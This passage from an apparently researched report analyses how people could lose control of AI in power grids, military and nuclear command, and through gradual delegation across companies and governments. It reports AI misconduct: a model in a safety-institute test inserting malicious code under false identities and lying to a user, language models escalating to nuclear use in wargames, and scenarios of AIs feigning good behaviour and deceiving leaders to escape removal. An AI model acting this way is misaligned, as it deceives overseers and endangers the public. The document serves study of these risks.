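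For companies that do want AI, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits what the system can reach and how much damage it could do, and keeps a way to reverse its actions. They also propose that companies measure how long it takes to contain unsafe behaviour after it starts. A detector that raises the alarm in a second is of little use if staff then spend an hour deciding who may disconnect the system. According to the review, it is often unclear who is responsible for this decision, especially where an outside vendor controls the model.

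The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Once the duties for such systems apply, their makers will have to design them so that people can override or stop them, and so that overseers stay aware of the risk of trusting the systems too much. This directly addresses the problem of nominal control. But the Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so the product in the lockout scenario might escape these duties. Even where the duties apply, a stop button won't protect anyone if the AI treats pressing it as an attack.

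Falling back on manual control also becomes harder as grids change. Crews need practice to run a grid by hand, and they get less of it as automation improves. They can close the breakers at a substation, but a growing share of electricity passes through rooftop solar panels and home batteries, which are so numerous that only software can adjust them every few minutes. A grid that relies on such devices would need simple, fixed controls to fall back on, separate from any AI that normally manages them.

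## Military command and nuclear weapons

Armed forces, like electricity companies, were letting machines make some fast decisions long before modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect a missile heading for a ship, classify it as a threat and fire before a sailor could approve the shot. Aiming a gun, showing a general where the enemy is and launching nuclear missiles are very different uses of software. States have delegated different amounts in each case and made different promises about which decisions people will keep.

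| Decision | What machines do by late 2026 | What states have promised |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and firing | Some defensive guns and missiles fire automatically; some drones find their own targets | The United States promises "appropriate" human judgement; the UN has passed non-binding resolutions |
| Advising commanders | AI supports intelligence work and operations in real wars | Very little that is specific |
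| Launching nuclear weapons | No state has said that it lets AI do this | The United States, China, Britain and France have said that people will decide |

The promises are firmest where states have handed over least. Hardly any of them cover advice, although advice influences the other two decisions.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. With some drones in Ukraine, an operator picks the target and software steers the last stretch after jamming cuts the radio link. People still choose the area, the time and the kind of target, so these weapons are more like the relays on an electricity grid than a system that makes its own plans. An AI ordered to clear a valley of enemy troops would have to work out for itself who counted as the enemy and how much harm to villagers was acceptable.

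The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, for further talks on autonomous weapons. The nonbinding resolution mentions the idea of banning some of these weapons and regulating the rest.

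In 2026 Anthropic and the American government went to court over who may set limits on the military's use of AI. They had been negotiating a $200 million contract for military use of Claude. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected any limits from a private contractor. In March, after the talks collapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage by an adversary.

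According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon says that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. The Justice Department added that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation. That worry is reasonable if the government's forces depend on Claude, but it is also a reason not to become so dependent on a system.

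A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the designation in March and called it "illegal and baseless" in August. But the Pentagon had issued a parallel designation under another law, and a court in Washington upheld that one in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was two to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

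The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complaining on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two limits the company says it insisted on.

These rulings concern procurement law, due process and free speech, not whether a language model should control a weapon. The reports show that the Pentagon wanted no contractor to rule out AI control of autonomous weapons, but they don't show that it had given Claude such control. One company's refusal may change little. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) cites records that The Intercept sued to obtain, which show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The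 counterfactual test would require removing all of these suppliers together, along with whatever the armed forces could build themselves.

### How advice becomes a decision

The Pentagon kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran after the dispute began, according to The Washington Post, as quoted in The Week. Adevărul relays a report that American forces also used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither account explains what Claude did. The military would delegate much more to Claude by having it propose which buildings to bomb than by having it summarise intercepted messages, though an officer would formally make the decision in both cases.

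Control over a decision can pass to advisory software without any change in the rules. Suppose that software sorts the day's intelligence, lists possible targets and ranks them. At first, analysts check each target against the original images. Because the software is usually right, the commander moves some of the analysts to other work, and the rest have time to check only the cases that the software flags as doubtful. Officers have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation. After a year, the commander still signs every order but no longer has the staff or the information to challenge the software's recommendations.

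When decisions must be made quickly, people can lose practical control of a system even if they keep the authority to overrule it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to hold fire, but they had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

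Experiments suggest that experience and training affect automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore lead officers to trust AI more without helping them spot its mistakes.

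The results for future officers are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less susceptible to automation bias than a similar sample of the general public, and had better-calibrated views of AI. This is evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. However, cadets in an experiment aren't short of sleep or under fire, and they haven't spent a year using a system that is nearly always right.

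The study also finds that correcting automation bias does not automatically correct algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. An officer who ignores a correct warning can also get people killed. The study adds that some of the risk comes from decisions by senior commanders, which no test of individual operators would detect. In the target list example, the commander who reassigned the analysts did the damage.

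### Language models in simulated wars

If commanders come to follow AI advice, the content of that advice matters. In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The study ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

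The researchers scored each action by its severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and no model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any scenario. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in about one or two of every thousand actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions. It once explained an attack by saying that many countries had such weapons and concluding, "We have it! Let's use it."

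These models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the problem is manageable, because two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame substantially reduced escalation. But if small changes to the set-up can reduce escalation, others, such as an alarmist briefing, might increase it.

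Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random "accident" sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model was told the change was accidental.

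At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choices to the maximum. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

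The rules of the game make these figures less alarming. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so a player trying to win had a reason to escalate. Losing a city affected only a model's position in the game. No people played under the same rules, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

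His finding about deadlines is harder to dismiss. In games without a time limit, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Anyone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not account for the whole change. But a president who believed missiles were on their way would need advice under a very short deadline.

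### What states have promised about nuclear launch

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called this the first such statement by the two countries. China's official summary made the same point, according to the newspaper Dawn.

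The statement is one sentence long, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and includes no way to check that either side complies. It would allow an AI to detect the supposed attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person then made the decision. The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022, when they committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Even this commitment is open to interpretation, because an analyst who passes on an AI's summary is involved in informing the decision.

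Congress took a similar position in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy carries no penalties. A stricter bill from 2023, which Rivera and colleagues mention, would have made human oversight of nuclear launches a legal requirement, but it did not pass. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's warheads, voted against it.

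The American policy protects the steps between the president's order and the launch, but not the president's own judgement. He can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, so if an AI adviser misled him, there might be no other decision-maker to correct the mistake.

### Petrov and Perimeter

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

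Petrov contributed knowledge that the satellite system lacked about how a nuclear war would probably begin and how far to trust the equipment. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them, so the incident does not prove that he prevented a war. But if an automatic system had launched missiles as soon as the satellites reported an attack, his doubts could not have stopped it.

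At about this time, the Soviet Union was building Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, later described how it operated. The leadership would activate it in a crisis. It would then use sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still communicate with the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority passed to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

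Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version with no officers in the bunker, but the Soviet Union did not build it. The sunlight that misled Petrov's satellites would not have triggered even that version, because the system would have checked for real explosions. But a nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb might have triggered it if communications had failed at the same time. There would have been no officers in the bunker to wonder why there had been only one explosion, or to decide that revenge was pointless once their own country was in ruins.

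Perimeter's defenders argue that a leader who is sure his country will retaliate even if he dies has less reason to launch on the first warning. He can wait to see whether the missiles are real, which gives someone like Petrov time to identify a false alarm. If this is correct, delegating retaliation in advance makes accidental war less likely, at least while the sensors work and the other side knows about the system. An automatic threat can deter only an enemy that knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

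Better software might also have recognised the sunlight. Keeping AI out of early warning would not prevent the mistakes that older machines make. Safety depends on whether the person who receives the warning can compare it with other evidence.

### If people keep the authority to launch

RAND's extinction study lists deceiving decision-makers and taking unauthorised control as alternatives to formal delegation. If every nuclear state keeps its promises and no AI ever has authority to launch a weapon, the remaining risk depends on how plausible those two routes are.

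Deception could begin with the warning system. On 9 November 1979, computers at North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and the alarm ended within minutes. To repeat the error deliberately, an AI would also have to deceive those stations. That would be difficult while they had separate equipment and staff, but much easier if one AI model combined all their data and wrote the summary that everybody read.

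Even without false reports of missiles in flight, forged messages or videos might start a conventional war that later turned nuclear, or convince each side that the other was preparing to attack, as the rival AIs do in *AI 2027*. An AI could do this without being given any authority, for example by running on stolen computers and sending forgeries to journalists and intelligence services. However, governments have long experience with forged evidence, and a leader who receives an alarming video can call his opponent before acting on it.

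*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) examines how AI might persuade people to make decisions that weaken control over AI. It names five settings where this would be especially dangerous: safety research at leading AI companies, those companies' security systems, military decision support, the development and use of autonomous weapons, and critical national infrastructure. Its five scenarios all take place inside AI companies, and it leaves the military settings to institutions with closer ties to them. Its method is still useful for the military case because it divides persuasion into steps that can each fail. The AI has to discuss the matter with the right person and try to mislead them, that person has to believe it, and someone has to carry out the decision.

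There is some evidence that AI will try to manipulate people. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It submitted the code under a false identity, endorsed it under another, and urged the project's maintainer by email to accept it. When a user asked questions, it gave false reassurances. People on the project were suspicious and the attempt failed. Levy and colleagues expect leading models to have an extremely low tendency to manipulate people by default. Nobody has shown that an AI could talk a president into a nuclear war.

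Levy and colleagues also surveyed eight researchers about the company scenarios. On average, the researchers estimated that a scheming AI would raise the chance of a harmful decision by about 20 to 30 percentage points, but they disagreed sharply about which scenarios were the most dangerous. These estimates are weak evidence about generals, because so few people answered and the questions were about a different setting. Generals might be harder to persuade because they expect enemies to deceive them. But an officer who already accepts the AI's advice out of habit needs no persuading, and Levy and colleagues set this kind of automation bias aside as a separate problem.

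Intruders seem least likely to succeed at launching the missiles themselves. A launch requires authentication codes and the cooperation of several people, and governments keep the networks involved separate from the internet. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore a poor guide to how AI agents would do against a missile silo. But an intruder might cause a war by disabling early-warning satellites or military communications during a crisis, because a government could mistake the failure for the start of an attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that even a non-nuclear attack on such systems might justify a nuclear response.

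Under the counterfactual test, AI does not need formal launch authority to bring about nuclear war. Removing that authority eliminates the most direct route, but AI could still use deception or disruption. Removing AI advisers as well would make deception harder, because a forgery from outside would have to get past human analysts. Forgery and intrusion would still be possible, since neither requires the victim to have delegated anything to AI.

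Those who think human control is enough can reply that these remaining routes depend on people making terrible mistakes, and that people have so far caught every false alarm in time. An AI seeking power would also have good reason to avoid a nuclear war, which could destroy the power stations and chip factories it needed. This is a strong argument against expecting a patient AI to start such a war deliberately. It is weaker for a system that misjudges a crisis or pursues a narrow goal without considering what a war would do to it.

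The record of false alarms is also less reassuring than it looks. Only a few have been serious, and in 1979 and 1983 people had several minutes to use at least one source of information that the faulty system did not control. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, and a government that feared this might want AI to combine the evidence and recommend a response faster than its staff could. The president would still decide, but would have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

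## Many small handovers in companies and governments

A company that lets software choose its suppliers takes a much smaller risk than a state that automates its missile launches. But several writers think people could lose control of their future through a very large number of small handovers like the company's, each sensible at the time. No AI system has to break into anything in these accounts, and in some of them every system does exactly what its owner asks. Some of the writers fear what this loss of control would lead to, while others think a world that no longer responds to people would already be a catastrophe.

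### What software can measure

Paul Christiano, then an AI alignment researcher at OpenAI, described an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts by noting that trial and error works only where somebody can measure the result fairly soon. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the one that works best. It can't use this method to learn whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that soon. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it improves persuasion much faster than it improves Bob's judgement.

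Christiano expects institutions to use this power to pursue stand-ins for what they want. Suppose a police force tells its AI to reduce complaints. At first the AI might suggest better patrols. Once the easy improvements run out, it might find that complaints also fall when the form is long and confusing, or when the public doesn't hear about police failures. For a while, the city can fix the measure, perhaps by surveying residents. But eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to fix, so they give that job to AI as well, which requires another measure. Christiano expects companies to end up profiting by manipulating customers, and legislatures to pass laws that only seem to solve problems.

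People get richer for a while, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that holds back falls behind its rivals. Christiano doubts there would be any moment when everyone agreed that control had been slipping away.

The second half of his essay adds AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as this earns them more responsibility. Then a war or a natural disaster strikes when society can no longer manage without automation. Many systems fail together, and afterwards people cannot get rid of them. People could also lose control quietly. Generals might give an order to a largely automated army and find that it ignores them, and whatever they tried next might fail for the same reason.

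Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, complained in a comment on the post that readers had come away thinking the story involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, but said he had focused on the last period when people could still have prevented it. Shulman also doubted that the slow stage could last. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage, and people who could no longer undo it would soon lose nearly everything else. If he is right, the gradual loss of influence is a short stage on the way to a takeover.

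Christiano's argument doesn't depend on delegation throughout society, either. He says that if AI improved very quickly, there would be less time to deploy it widely, but much the same problems would arise inside an AI lab. *AI 2027* describes a similar scenario.

### Why institutions have had to serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that any AI seeks power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work and thought, so they would break down if they stopped meeting people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues believe this dependence does more than deliberate steering to keep the systems serving people, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

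In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to workers as pay. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because she can pay for it, and she can pay because somebody needs her work. If AI does her job better and for less, she loses her wage and, with it, her influence over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks but left the thinking around them to people, just as someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. AI could take over that thinking too. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so early wage gains could be misleading.

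Employers would have several reasons to replace workers with AI quickly. They can copy a trained AI system for the price of more computing, and they have far fewer legal duties when they use software than when they employ people. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because if students stop training for jobs they think will disappear, companies have fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

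Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of beliefs and habits that compete to spread. A belief that ruins its community tends to die out with that community, which has limited how much harm any lasting belief can do. If AI systems wrote, selected and increasingly read most of what circulated, a belief could thrive without people. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now imitate Sydney's manner after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to others, but people spread this one because they found it interesting.

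States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. AI could replace taxpayers, police and the clerks who bend harsh rules. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that has made these replacements to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and can therefore ignore its citizens.

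That comparison is the best real-world support for their argument, but it isn't conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and political scientists still dispute how much damage oil does to democracy. Pensioners also complicate the argument, since most do no paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that no democracy has yet been tested by conditions in which hardly anyone's work matters to the state.

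They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may live comfortably, from absolute disempowerment, in which people may struggle even to meet their basic needs:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on investments or state payments while AI makes most economic decisions | AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
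| Culture | People enjoy plentiful entertainment and AI company but have little effect on where culture goes | AI systems use people as a resource in ideological battles they barely understand |
| State | People vote and get good services while AI advises on the law, drafts it and carries it out | The state treats people as a risk to manage, under laws they cannot understand |

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, government and public opinion can spread damage just as easily as they can correct it. A healthy government might correct a failing economy, and public opinion might correct the government. But tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes.

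A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People could buy things again, but they would depend on the government's goodwill for that income. The government would no longer rely on their taxes, so it would have one less reason to keep their support. If it also regulated AI-made culture to protect the public, it would gain power over what people thought of the government.

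*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. This makes the counterfactual test awkward to apply. Gradual loss of control requires delegation as a whole, but preventing any single handover would make little difference because rivals would keep delegating.

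### Why people would agree to it

The most direct argument that people will hand over this much comes from *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, though the essay speaks only for its author. The author predicts that people "will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically", and will miss any chance to take them back. Safety researchers once argued about how tightly companies would confine advanced AI, and few expected companies to connect it to the open internet. Companies now routinely let their models write and run code, and customers connect them to their own tools and databases, because doing so makes money.

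In one thought experiment, two investment firms have equally good AI systems. At one firm, a team of ten staff study each recommended trade until they understand the reasons for it, while the other firm makes the trades without checking them. If each review takes one person ten minutes, the team can approve about 480 trades in an eight-hour day, while the firm without reviewers can make many thousands. If the AI is better than human traders, the firm that doesn't check will earn far more.

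In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent out many unintended orders. The firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes and soon had to merge with a competitor. Companies in a market therefore suffer for trusting bad software as well as for distrusting good software, but only when they bear the loss themselves. If a trading system made money in a way that slowly weakened the banks, a firm that never checked it would still outperform a careful rival, which might close before anybody noticed the damage.

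The author also argues that any system capable of threatening humanity will probably be running much of the economy already, because it would be the most capable system available and people use such systems wherever they are profitable. The argument holds only if developers sell their best systems, which OpenBrain does not do in *AI 2027*.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI grows. AI systems write emails at first, then run projects, departments and finally whole supply chains. Each step makes business faster and more complicated, so managers need more AI to keep up. Replacing the managers then comes to seem inevitable, although nobody set out to surrender authority. Armies are under the same pressure, because a country that took AI out of its forces would still face enemies who had kept theirs.

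But Hendrycks and colleagues count this as only one of three ways to lose control. The other two are that somebody might deliberately release a dangerous AI agent, and that automated AI research might accidentally advance faster than its developers' safeguards. Neither requires companies and governments in general to have handed over their decisions.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Katja Grace and two colleagues wrote in 2024, makes a similar division. It argues that people will probably give AI most decisions in which competence matters, and that AI will also be able to make decisions nobody gave it, because it will be good at manipulating situations. It also includes the counterargument that people do not generally lose power by owning software far better than they are at its job. A driver who follows satellite navigation still chooses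 where to go. This counterargument is more reassuring about tools that carry out a choice than about an adviser that people consult on what to choose.

### Why they might not take it back

People often answer such worries by saying that somebody could always switch the machines off. The MIRI essay calls this a "fabricated option", meaning something physically possible that nobody should expect to happen. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover asked people to dim their lights voluntarily for one minute instead. Power companies had existed for only about fifty years, but Hoover explained that a complete cut would cause deaths because hospitals, water supplies and fire protection already relied on electricity.

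The essay's modern examples are the blackouts of 2003 in the north-eastern United States and 2021 in Texas. Its figure of up to 90 deaths for 2003 matches a later statistical estimate for New York City alone. In Texas, the grid operator's emergency cuts lasted about three days, not "over two weeks" as the essay says. The essay's figure of 700 deaths there is an outside estimate, and the state's official count for the whole winter storm was 246. Even with these corrections, the blackouts show how quickly people die when something they depend on stops.

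They are weaker evidence about AI, because a government could withdraw a faulty AI system in stages or go back to an older version. According to the essay, AI is making it cheaper to switch software. That would help a hospital replace a bad AI system with a better one, but it would not bring back human staff who had left the profession years before.

An AI that works well is even harder to remove. The author imagines a hospital that saves a hundred lives a week, adopts AI and then saves two hundred. Removing the AI would now mean letting a hundred more patients die each week, even though the hospital would only be returning to a result everyone used to accept. The argument is sound but incomplete. If the AI is saving those patients, the hospital is right to keep it. The danger is that the hospital could become unable to remove the AI if it later goes wrong.

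The view that today's institutions are incapable of a large and costly response is too pessimistic. In the spring of 2020, governments in much of the world closed schools, shops and borders within weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19, even though they disagreed about how far to go and their citizens still argue about it. But those governments could point to overflowing hospitals in northern Italy. AI systems that worked well while people gradually lost influence would provide no such warning.

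In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined how this process might end, with people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to take it back. Having no alternative would be a problem even if the AIs were loyal, but only misaligned AIs would stop people from taking the work back.

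Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out the people who would fight back. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption to build up until society collapses. He argues that in both accounts every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology as opening a door that people then choose whether to go through.

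Jedlička also expects people to react to what they believe is coming. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval before such AI exists, and that upheaval could change or even reverse the course of AI adoption.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to oppose reform, and that a state with AI police could prevent protests. But they say little about when resistance might succeed, and he is right that a long loss of control without serious conflict would be unusual. Conflict would not necessarily stop the process, though, because a government frightened by riots over AI might give its police more AI.

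### Who decides when governments use AI

Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still formally make decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. No government is known to have gone that far, but in several real cases the person with authority over a decision does not settle it alone.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI system that began as an assistant on the state's online services portal, would become the minister responsible for public procurement. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to it step by step and that this would make them free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he holds the authority. If Diella does come to choose the winners, whoever writes the criteria for scoring bids will have much influence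 over the results. A corrupt official could write criteria that favour a relative's company, even if he could no longer intervene in each tender.

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write laws, track the effects of existing ones, and suggest changes to them. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. People still approve each law, but a system that picks out which laws need changing also influences what ministers discuss, and their approval will be a weaker check if they save time by reading less.

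The city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unknowingly passed a law written by ChatGPT. In 2023 a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, asked it to write a bill that would stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He didn't tell his colleagues where the text came from until after they had passed it unanimously and it had become law. The councillors still made the decision themselves, because the bill was short enough for them to judge on its merits. They would need help to judge a thousand-page tax code, and that help might come from the same AI that wrote it.

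Companies that use AI advice on prices face a similar problem. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords could set the software to accept recommendations automatically, and that staff who wanted to reject one had to justify it. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Landlords could still charge whatever they liked, but a manager with hundreds of flats would have had little reason to depart from the recommendations.

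Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a government can do with very simple software. In the late 2010s the scheme reclaimed welfare payments using an automated calculation that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. This produced false debts for people who had earned all their money in a few months, and officials had removed most of the human checks that might have caught the errors. The software did only arithmetic, and people had chosen the method, so the responsibility was theirs. After a legal challenge in 2019 the government abandoned the scheme, and it later repaid hundreds of thousands of people. The victims got their money back because they had courts, journalists and votes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this kind of influence over governments.

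### Whether losing influence is a catastrophe

If AI came to run most companies and ministries, and ran them honestly and well, people would be rich and safe but would have little say in major decisions. Whether to call this a catastrophe depends on what they would have lost.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes power over others, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from the power to do things oneself. A good basketball coach has power over his players without disempowering them. Bales describes three ways people could lose power. They could be dominated, with AI systems holding illegitimate power over them; incapacitated, meaning unable to build decent lives; or disenfranchised, with no influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales writes about AI that seizes power and sets gradual change aside, but his distinctions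 apply to gradual change too.

Relative disempowerment mostly amounts to disenfranchisement. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, since people could still run a flourishing society. Absolute disempowerment includes incapacitation, which almost everyone would call a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a much stronger case if relative disempowerment tends to become absolute. They think it could, because people without bargaining power might be unable to stop AI businesses from taking the land and energy that people depend on.

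Whether aligned AI would prevent this depends on whose wishes it serves. An AI system that faithfully obeys a property company may help it evict people. A tenant's equally faithful assistant could explain the law to her and warn her in time, but it could not make the company need her rent or the government need her vote. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore right that making each system obey its owner is not enough. Their argument is weaker if the systems also tell their owners frankly what is likely to happen and help them negotiate an agreement to avoid it. The owners would still have to accept that agreement, though each might gain by breaking it.

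Good treatment by AI also might not last. Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. She uses the comparison to show how hard it is to tell an honest applicant from a clever fraud. But even a child who chose an honest manager would depend on that manager staying honest. The child will eventually grow up and take over the company, whereas humanity might never become able to do the AI's job.

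Bales ends with ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment relies, including that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven AI systems. He says radical disempowerment could happen without all ten being true, so he does not present the handover as a strict requirement. *Takeover Not Required* does not present it as one either. It argues that people are likely to hand over control, and deliberately leaves aside how an AI might escape and build a base of its own.

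*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want to do instead of what AI might do. It defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things. People must be able to choose and change their goals. They need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of any organisation they rely on must also pursue goals that fit with theirs. People can lose any of these without an AI gaining control, as when an automated food supply collapses and everyone loses control of it.

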